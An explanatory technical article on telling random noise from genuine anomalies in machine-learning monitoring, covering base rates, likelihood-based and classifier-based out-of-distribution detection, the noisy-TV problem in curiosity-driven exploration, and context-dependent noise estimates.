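# Telling Random Noise from Genuine Anomalies in Machine Learning Monitoring

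## What separates noise from an anomaly, and why are most alarms false?

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that do not fit the usual pattern in data. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, and network administrators use it to catch intruders. Organisations also use it to monitor machine learning models, which are programs that learned their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A monitor can track a model's inputs, such as loan applications to a credit model or questions typed to a chatbot. It can also track the outputs and, in a neural network, the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Where the right answers come in later, as when a borrower repays or defaults, it can track performance, meaning how often the model was right.

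Monitors detect anomalies in much the same way whatever data they read. Aggarwal (2017), in *An Introduction to Outlier Analysis*, describes almost all detectors as building a model of the normal data and then measuring how badly each case fits it. This measurement is the anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual cases. The simplest example is the Z-value, |x − μ| / σ, which is the distance between a reading x and the average reading μ, divided by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the readings usually spread. Someone then has to pick a threshold for the score. Braei and Wagner (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-Series*, label a case x "anomaly" if its score φ(x) exceeds a threshold δ, and "normal" otherwise. A common rule of thumb for the Z-value is a threshold of 3. The monitor flags cases above the threshold, and a person usually then looks at them.

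Some systems give the analyst a list of cases ranked by score instead of applying a threshold. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2022) point out in *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* that the analyst must still choose where in the list to stop, and may base that choice on how many staff are free that day.

### Mechanism, size and interest

The most quoted definition of an outlier comes from the statistician Douglas Hawkins, who in 1980 described it as an observation so far from the others that it raises the suspicion of "a different mechanism" behind it. According to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023), Hawkins distinguished two sources of outliers. Some are just extreme values from a heavy-tailed distribution, where such values are fairly common, so the suspicion can be wrong. Others come from a second distribution whose values have contaminated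 the good data. Two readings can be equally far from the rest and have different sources, and you can't tell the source from the readings alone.

Aggarwal places data on a scale, with normal data at one end, anomalies at the other and noise in between. Some writers call the noise "weak outliers" and the anomalies "strong outliers". *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) attributes weak outliers to the statistical variation of a random quantity, while strong ones may come from a different mechanism. Aggarwal acknowledges that the boundaries on the scale are ad hoc and that a noisy process will often produce points extreme enough to pass for anomalies.

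For Aggarwal, the analyst's interest ultimately determines whether a point is noise or an anomaly. He illustrates this with two scatter plots containing the same clusters. In one, point A sits alone in empty space and is obviously an anomaly. In the other, random points surround A, and it is probably one more of them. But if the analyst has learned from past cases that only records with high values on both axes matter, A is noise in both plots and a different point, B, is the anomaly. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) similarly defines noise as something in the data that does not interest the analyst and gets in the way of the analysis. In Braei and Wagner's example of medical images, a tumour is an anomaly and random variation in brightness is noise.

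The literature uses three criteria to separate noise from anomalies: where the case came from, how far it deviates, and whether anyone cares about it. Writers switch between them with little warning. The three often agree, but not always. Olteanu and colleagues mention a faulty sensor that stops updating for a while and repeats its last value. A different mechanism produces these readings and the operator would want to know about the fault, yet each reading is ordinary on its own. An intruder who imitates a normal user produces the same combination on purpose. The size of a deviation also means little without context. Chandola and colleagues note that a small fluctuation in body temperature may be an anomaly, while a similar one in a share price is normal.

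### Chance causes and assignable causes

Manufacturers faced this problem long before anyone monitored software. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asks the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly. No two come out alike, and nobody can name all the reasons. Shewhart called such unknown causes chance causes. When the system of chance causes is constant, nobody can predict exactly how the next *a* will look, but one person's *a*'s will vary within a fairly stable range. Factories usually also have causes outside the constant system, which an engineer can find and remove. Shewhart called these assignable causes. Most people now call chance causes "common causes" and assignable causes "special causes".

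Shewhart used past experience to set limits on the variation that a manufacturer should leave to chance. One example covers the share of defective items in two telephone products over twelve months. Product A went outside its limits in May (3.0% defective) and October (2.8%), so the advice was to look for a cause. Product B also reached 3.0% in one month but stayed within its limits, mostly because its samples were smaller. Inspectors checked about 150 items of B in an average month, compared with about 480 of A, and small samples vary more by chance.

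In a second example, engineers took 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of a new insulating material and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits, so the engineers looked for causes of variation, and found and removed several. The next series stayed inside the limits, and considerable further work found no other causes. Shewhart thought that only this kind of experience could justify a set of limits, because statistical theory alone does not determine where to put them. Theory does imply that some share of readings will fall outside the limits even when nothing has changed, unless the limits are so wide that no reading can ever cross them.

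That share depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Olteanu and colleagues imagine an instrument that measures a true value of 100, with errors that follow the standard bell curve. About 95% of readings fall between 98 and 102. A reading of 103 or more occurs 0.13% of the time (its p-value, the probability that a normal case would look at least as unusual), and they would call it noisy. A reading of 105 or more occurs less than once in three million readings, and they would call it anomalous. Then they replace the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which has the same variance but heavier tails, and a reading of 105 or more occurs more than once in 2,500 readings. A correctly working instrument that takes a million readings a day would produce such a value about twice a week under the bell curve and over 400 times a day under the Laplace distribution.

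### What a flag can mean

A workable vocabulary has to combine mechanism, size and interest, because none of them is enough alone. Noise is variation that the normal process produces by chance and that carries no information the monitor's users need. An anomaly comes from a different process and is of interest to those users. Many cases fit neither definition because they come from a changed process but are harmless. These are benign novelty. Braei and Wagner give the example of a new pattern of traffic to a server after somebody has installed a new protocol. The detector is statistically correct to flag the traffic, but the only response needed is to update the monitor. According to Chandola and colleagues, novelties are usually distinguished by being added to the model of what is normal once they are detected.

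Noise and benign novelty need different fixes. Raising the threshold will reduce the flags caused by noise, but it may do little about the new protocol, which can keep setting off an outdated monitor with every connection until someone updates the model. Deciding which changes are benign is also a hard problem. For the person who opens the flagged case, however, both noise and benign novelty are false alarms, meaning flagged cases that are not anomalies.

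### The arithmetic of rare events

A detector's detection rate, or recall, is the share of anomalies that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, with benign novelty counted as normal. Engineers can estimate both by running the detector on cases whose status they already know. The person who reads the flags needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are anomalies. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are anomalies. Improving the detector does not change the base rate.

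The formula takes a few lines. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, and let N cases arrive. Of these, bN are anomalies, and the monitor flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are normal, and the monitor flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given an anomaly into the probability of an anomaly given a flag.

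Now take a monitor that sees 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 10 are anomalies. It flags 90% of anomalies and only 0.1% of normal cases, which sounds excellent. It catches 9 of the 10 anomalies. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 normal cases, which is about 1,000. Precision is 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 flags in every 100 are false. Raising the detection rate to a perfect 100% would lift precision only to 1.0%. Nearly all the leverage is in the false-alarm rate:

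| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The usual summary figures don't show that most alarms are false. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor labels correctly, is useless here because a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time, while the one in the example is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the base rate. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of equal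 width, a detector with the example's error rates has an AUROC of about 0.999, even though its precision is 0.9%.

Neglecting the base rate is a well-known error of intuition. Stefan Axelsson showed how it applies to computer security in a 1999 paper and a fuller version the next year. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then imagines a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detection rate were perfect, and 58% would be real if it were 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in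 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the system caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would by then be ignoring the alarms. When intrusions are this rare, however, almost every record without an alarm is unrelated to an intrusion, even if the detector is poor.

The argument is weakest in its inputs, because Axelsson had no measured rate of intrusions and said that the figures were assumptions. The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves traces in far more than ten records, which raises the base rate. In the running example, if each of the 10 anomalies showed up in 1,000 cases instead of one, the base rate would be 1%, and the same error rates would give a precision of 90%. The earlier paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson,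 1999), considers a version of this objection, that systems built to recognise a stolen identity fit the scenario less well. It responds that many attacks are more immediate, so the monitor cannot observe the intruder for long beforehand.

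## Why is it not enough to flag whatever is improbable?

When anomalies are rare, a monitor must raise very few false alarms, so its anomaly score has to rank cases well. The obvious score to try is improbability, which involves fitting a probability distribution to normal data and flagging any new case that is improbable under it. The Z-value already does this for a single reading, because a bell curve is lowest at the readings furthest from the average.

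With continuous data, the probability of any exact value is zero, so the monitor has to use a probability density p(x), which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. It flags x if p(x) is below some level λ, which the builders might choose so that 95% of normal cases have a density above it. Christopher Bishop described this method in 1994, but for a long time nobody could fit a good density to anything as complicated as a photograph. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new samples from it, made this possible. One type, the normalizing flow, is an invertible function that turns an image into a list of numbers that should look like random draws from a bell curve, and it can compute p(x) exactly.

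### Foreign images with high likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such densities could pick out foreign images. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of dogs, ships, trucks and other objects. They then compared the likelihoods (densities) it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house-number photographs 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house-number photographs.

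A detector built on these likelihoods is much worse than guessing. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* and got an AUROC of 0.083, meaning that the house number had the lower likelihood in only about 8% of pairs.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, the reversal occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

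Their explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so they are closer to the centre of the distribution than the training data. Greying the photographs, which moves every pixel value towards the middle, raised their likelihood too.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, normal data are almost never near the centre, so a point can be anomalous because it is too close to it. For example, a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions describes 1,000 independent readings that each follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin, where every reading is exactly 0. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared readings, each of which averages 1, so r² is usually close to 1,000 and r is close to √1,000, or 31.6.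 The standard deviation of r is about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 28 and 35 from the origin.

In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a distance of 31.6. Samples still almost never land near the origin because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^999, and the product of volume and density peaks at about 31.6. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence will almost never occur.

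Nearly all the samples fall in the typical set, which consists of the points whose −log p(x) is within a small distance ε of its average, the entropy. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test based on this idea that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images, compares the result with the average for the training data, and uses held-back normal images to decide how big a difference is suspicious. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all of the ten-image ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

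The test fails when foreign data have ordinary likelihoods. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, its likelihoods for faces and for CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value. Another model, trained on clothing, flagged 1% of 25-image batches of letters, compared with 5% of batches of clothing. The test can also fail for the Gaussian. The point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 passes because it is exactly √1,000 from the origin, although no random sample would look like that.

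Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use more of the information by running a single image through a flow and checking whether the resulting numbers follow a bell curve and have no repeating patterns. The all-ones point would fail this check. Their method beat plain likelihood and typicality in their comparisons between image datasets.

### Background and complexity

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the likelihood but tried to remove the effect of the background, which they blamed for distorting it. In their model of clothing images, likelihood depended heavily on the number of black pixels, and handwritten digits have many. In a model of bacterial DNA, it depended on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. They trained a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the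 data so that it would learn mostly the background, then scored each case by log p(x) − log p_background(x). They chose the amount of corruption using other foreign data, but also showed that simulated foreign data could be used instead.

Serrà and colleagues attributed the high likelihoods to the images' simplicity. When they progressively smoothed images of random noise, the likelihood rose at every step. Their anomaly score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. A simple image compresses well, so less is subtracted from its score, which offsets the higher likelihood it gets for being simple.

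| Correction | Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background model (Ren and colleagues) | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Background model | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Background model | Known bacteria | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Compressed size, Glow (Serrà and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
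| Compressed size, Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Compressed size, PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.642 | 0.589 |

Both corrections work very well on the cases that made the problem well known. They help much less when the foreign data resemble the normal data in background and complexity, and in the last row the correction makes the results worse. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting compressed size is not guaranteed to help when the normal data are simpler than the anomalies. All these methods, including typicality, still reduce a case to one or a few numbers derived from its likelihood, a limitation that *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises.

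A less pessimistic view is that the models were not good enough. According to *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), we should expect a model that does not match the true distribution to assign high likelihoods to foreign data. If so, a perfect model would solve the problem.

### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not make flagging improbable data reliable. The numbers in a dataset are one description of some underlying event, and an invertible function can convert them into another description with exactly the same information. With unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should therefore reach the same verdict from either description, a principle that density thresholds violate.

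Which of two payments looks more suspicious can depend on the scale a bank uses to record them, even when the probability densities are exactly right. Suppose the natural logarithms of a customer's payments follow a bell curve centred on the logarithm of $50, with a standard deviation of 1. If the bank records logarithms, the density at $1 is about 150 times lower than at $500, so the $1 payment looks more suspicious. If the bank records dollars, the density at $500 is over three times lower than at $1, so the $500 payment does.

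The change-of-variables formula explains the switch. If z = f(x), where f is invertible, then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|.

The density falls where f stretches the axis, because the same probability covers a longer interval, and rises where f squeezes the axis. In higher dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, replaces dz/dx.

Le Lan and Dinh then choose an f that removes all differences in density. Let F(x) be the share of normal readings at or below x, and let z = F(x). The slope of F is the original density, so the new density is p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. For a standard bell curve, the density at x = 4 is about 3,000 times lower than at x = 0. After the change, the two readings sit at 0.99997 and 0.5 and both have a density of 1, so no density threshold can separate them. Typicality can't separate them either,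 because every point now has exactly the average log density. The change loses no information, because applying the inverse of F recovers the original readings. An engineer might still distrust 0.99997 because it is near the edge, but only by assuming that faults tend to produce extreme readings, which can't be learned from the density. The same construction works in any number of dimensions, one coordinate at a time.

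For practically any continuous positive score assigned to the points, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score by stretching one coordinate by the right amount at each point. Fixing the distribution in advance, for example as a standard Gaussian, does not solve this problem. In two or more dimensions, there is always an invertible map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged and swaps the densities of any chosen normal point and any chosen anomalous one. This also limits tests on the numbers inside a flow, such as the one by Bomatter and colleagues, since two equally perfect flows could give different results about which image looks like noise.

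The problem arises even without contrived coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh generated a picture in which nearly all pixels were shades of near-black and about one in a thousand was white. The dark shades covered a range of colours a thousand times larger, so white and near-black had the same density. A density threshold would miss the white pixels, which most people would pick out as anomalies, and flag only one particular dark grey.

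This argument against relying on better models depends on Le Lan and Dinh's assumption that normal data have some density everywhere, however small. If the normal process could never produce an image of a house number, a perfect model would give such images zero density in any coordinates, and a high likelihood would have to be an error in the model. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere.

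Their proof covers continuous data, but text and categories have a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as one category. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a perfect model of breeds makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed, which doesn't help someone looking for animals that are neither.

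Density thresholds can still work well on tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested 14 methods on 47 tabular datasets. The plain likelihood of a flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the runner-up. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations between them. They used the test results to choose each method's settings, which inflates all 14 scores. They also counted a reversal only if most rival detectors did clearly better, which excluded one dataset where the flow scored below 0.5. Still, the contrast with images is large. It is consistent with the argument about coordinates, which shows that density thresholds aren't guaranteed to work, but some coordinates may happen to suit the task. Unlike pixels, table columns are often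 there because someone expected them to matter.

### Classifiers as detectors

Many monitors reuse the classifier they are supposed to protect instead of estimating densities. A neural classifier turns an input into features, the activations in its second-to-last layer. From these it computes a score for each class it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One popular anomaly score is the classifier's uncertainty, for instance a low probability for the top class. Another is the distance between the input's features and those of the training data, usually the Mahalanobis distance, a many-dimensional version of the Z-value. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

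Uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. The opposite error occurs in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where some pictures show objects from several classes. A classifier is rightly unsure how to label these, but they are normal data. Uncertainty separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues argue that isolating the uncertainty caused by too little training data does not fix this, because it is still uncertainty about the label.

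The tests covered 14 image classifiers and three sets of foreign images: objects outside ImageNet's classes, textures, and photographs of plant and animal species. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagging images with a low top-class probability missed 66.5% of foreign images on average. Three other formulas for uncertainty missed over 60%.

Results were worse for a language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging the cases where the model was uncertain missed 95–96% of sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than flagging 5% of cases at random. It missed 83–88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Missing the caption pairs may not matter, though, because the task is the same and only the kind of text differs. If the model still judges those pairs correctly,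 they are benign novelty and a user may prefer no flag.

Feature distance has a different weakness, because training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task does not require. One network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

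To test whether better distance measures could help, they trained a linear classifier on labeled features of both normal and foreign images. Even this could not fully separate the difficult sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate more. In a second experiment, keeping only the feature dimensions most useful against a given foreign dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the dimensions that best exposed unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at finding textures and species. In practice, nobody can tell which dimensions to keep without knowing what the anomalies will look like.

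Larger models reduce these errors slowly. Among 12 models, the largest, trained on internet-scale data, still had over 5 percentage points of the supposedly irreducible error on unfamiliar objects. In a comparison of 54 models, the more accurate classifiers were generally also better at detecting unfamiliar objects. The sharpest improvement came from models pretrained on data that included the larger image collection from which the test's "unknown" objects came.

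Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes to a classifier's training data and trains it to spread its probabilities evenly over all the labels for those images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the known classes. A network trained to give low confidence to anything unusual also gives low confidence to a blurred photograph of a dog, which it might otherwise have recognised.

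### Saying what the anomalies look like

The remedies that work best all use some information about the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making that information explicit by scoring each case with the ratio p_normal(x) / p_background(x), where the background is a guess at how anomalies are distributed. A low ratio suggests an anomaly. Changing the coordinates used to record the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio stays the same.

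Bishop's original rule is the special case with a uniform background. Anyone who flags whatever has a low density therefore assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the coordinates in use. The bank that records dollars assumes that fraudulent payments are spread evenly over dollar amounts, and the bank that records logarithms assumes the same over orders of magnitude. Either assumption might be reasonable, but the bank should know which one it has made. The corrupted data of Ren and colleagues and the compressor of Serrà and colleagues serve as other backgrounds.

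An example from Li and colleagues shows how much a correct guess about the anomalies can improve detection. Normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the normal readings, −3 and 3 are equally improbable, and ranking readings by improbability gives an AUROC of 0.855. The ratio of the anomalous density to the normal one is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so ranking readings from high to low gives the best AUROC any detector can achieve here, 0.921. A density model can produce that ranking only if its centre is moved far below 0, which makes it a very poor description of normal readings.

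A detector can work well if its builders know roughly what they are looking for, as when a bank has records of past fraud. If they specify nothing about the anomalies, no test is guaranteed to beat random guessing, a result that Le Lan and Dinh cite from concurrent work. But if their guess is too narrow, the detector can miss anomalies that don't fit it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

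## How can a monitor tell unpredictability from novelty?

When nobody can describe the anomalies in advance, monitors often use prediction error instead of a density. The monitor predicts each reading from other available data, such as the next minute's server traffic from the past hour's. The anomaly score is the distance between the prediction and the reading. A large error may mean that something new has happened, or that nobody could have predicted the reading, as when many users happen to click at the same moment.

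Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin word for dice), which is chance that more data cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data can remove. The next roll of a die known to be fair involves only aleatoric uncertainty. If a die may be loaded and has been rolled only three times, the next roll involves both kinds, and a few thousand more rolls would remove nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty.

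In a simple case the two add up. Suppose readings vary around an unknown average with standard deviation σ, and the monitor predicts the next one by averaging n past readings. The expected squared error is

σ² + σ²/n.

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If σ is 4, the expected squared error is 32 after one past reading and 16.16 after a hundred, and it never falls below 16. The monitor measures only the total, so it can't determine from a single large error which term caused it.

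Real models have further sources of error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources in all: too few similar examples in training, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. A large error is a sign of novelty only when it comes from the first source.

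### The noisy-TV problem

The clearest experiments on this confusion come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If rewards are rare, the agent may never find one, so researchers often add a bonus for curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the bonus should equal the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding a bonus, which pushes the agent to explore. But static on a television never becomes predictable, so an agent can collect the bonus forever by watching it.

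*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested what had mostly been a thought experiment. An agent started in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with the only reward in the furthest room. Without a curiosity bonus it never found the reward, but with one it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the reward consistently after much longer training.

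One remedy is to predict the amount of noise as well as the next observation. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output a prediction and the variance it expected around that prediction. The novelty bonus was the squared error minus the expected variance. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus stayed large for the random pairs when it was the squared error alone, but eventually became the same for both kinds of pair when the expected variance was subtracted.

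Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward falling error instead of high error, an approach they call learning-progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation and is updated at regular intervals. A second network learns how large an error the previous version of the first would be expected to make in a given situation. The bonus is

expected log error before the update − log error after it.

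An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error receives reward in a new room while it is learning the layout. On average it receives none for watching static, because its error is as large after the update as before.

On the digit pairs, the bonus for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which favoured the random pairs for part of that time. Hou and colleagues also tested their agent on a simulated car on a hill, adding an action that replaced the car's readings with random numbers. This noise cut the share of positions and speeds that the agent explored from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12.4%. The six rival methods lost between 33% and 86%. Four of them explored more than Hou and colleagues' agent when there was no noise, and the best still reached 61.0% with noise. With five runs per method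 and a standard deviation of almost 15 points, the agent's lead under noise is uncertain, so its resistance to noise is better established than its overall superiority.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead subtracts a learned noise floor from the prediction error, meaning the error that would remain after training had finished. The test world is a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half the pictures are fixed, and in the other every pixel is a fresh coin toss on each visit. With raw error as the bonus, the model's error on the fixed pictures was 7.11 after 35,000 steps. Guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing useful about the half it could have learned. Wandering at random gave 2.35, and subtracting the noise floor gave 1.86.

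A bonus for unfamiliar pictures did almost as badly as raw error, at 6.84, because each screen of static is a picture the agent has never seen. A monitor that flags whatever differs from its past data has the same problem, because noise is new every time.

Falling prediction error can help a monitor rule out noise, but it can't separate benign novelty from anomalies. Error falls as the monitor trains on anything with a learnable pattern, so a harmless new network protocol would look much like a new kind of attack. The method is also harder to use in monitoring than in exploration. An agent can return to a puzzling place and train on what it finds, while a bank may see a particular fraud only once. Training on flagged cases also risks teaching the monitor that an attack is normal.

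### Dividing by the expected noise

A monitor that can't retrain on each case can still learn in advance how noisy each situation usually is. The ordinary Z-value extends to predictions as

Z = (y − f(x)) / S,

where y is the reading, x is the context, f(x) is the predicted reading and S is the typical size of the error over all the training data. The flaw is that S is the same everywhere. An error of 4 units is 4 standard deviations where the noise is 1 unit, but only 1 where it is 4.

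Suppose half the cases come from each of these two contexts. The pooled S is then about 2.9, so an error of 4 scores 1.4 in either context. With a threshold of 3, the monitor ignores errors as large as 8.7 units in the quiet context, where an error that size is enormous. In the noisy context, if the noise follows a bell curve, the monitor flags about 2.9% of normal cases, over ten times the 0.27% expected at that threshold.

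The fix is to replace S with σ(x), the noise expected in context x. A monitor can learn it from the errors r on normal data by choosing the variance v(x) that minimises the average of

r²/v(x) + log v(x).

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the errors, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large. In any given context, their sum is smallest when v equals the average squared error.

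*Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medicine, where doctors judge the width of a patient's aorta against age, sex, height and weight. It uses two Gaussian processes, which are flexible curves with a margin of error that widens where data are sparse. One predicts the reading and the other predicts the noise, and together they produce a score with an interval around it. A wide interval means there is too little data on similar patients to judge the reading, and the monitor can leave it unclassified.

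They tested the method on five public datasets after shifting a few values in each by 10% to 50% of the dataset's range. The table gives the AUROC for their method, the same method with constant noise, a plain Z-value with a straight-line prediction, and isolation forest, a popular detector that doesn't distinguish between context and reading.

| Detector | Abalone (shellfish) | Concrete | Electric motors | Fish toxicity | Yachts |
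|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent noise | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Same method, constant noise | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Plain Z-value | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Isolation forest | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The plain Z-value comes within 0.03 of the new method on four of the five datasets. Bindini and colleagues say earlier comparisons left out the plain Z-value. Even on the yacht dataset, the version with constant noise reaches 0.95, so most of the improvement there came from better prediction rather than a better estimate of the noise.

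Context-dependent noise matters more at the top of the list of flagged cases. The area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates, was 0.88 on the yacht data with context-dependent noise and 0.57 without it. The gain on the other datasets was at most 0.08. Declining to judge the 5% of cases with the widest intervals raised the AUROC on the concrete data from 0.89 to 0.92.

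A larger comparison shows a similar pattern. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses each row of a table into a smaller set of numbers, predicts each number from the others, and divides the squared error by a learned variance. Over 57 datasets, removing the division lowered the average AUROC only from 0.808 to 0.792, but it lowered the average area under the precision–recall curve from 0.551 to 0.495. When anomalies are rare, the second measure better reflects the quality of the list of flagged rows that a reviewer would read.

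### The hidden assumption in reconstruction error

Many monitors for images and sensor data use an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each case into a short code and then rebuilds the case from it. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal cases well and anomalies badly, so the squared reconstruction error R serves as the anomaly score. This looks like a score without statistical assumptions, but Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, show that it contains one. If the errors in a case of d numbers follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, then

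−log p = R/(2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²).

Ranking cases by R is the same as ranking them by improbability only if σ is the same for every case.

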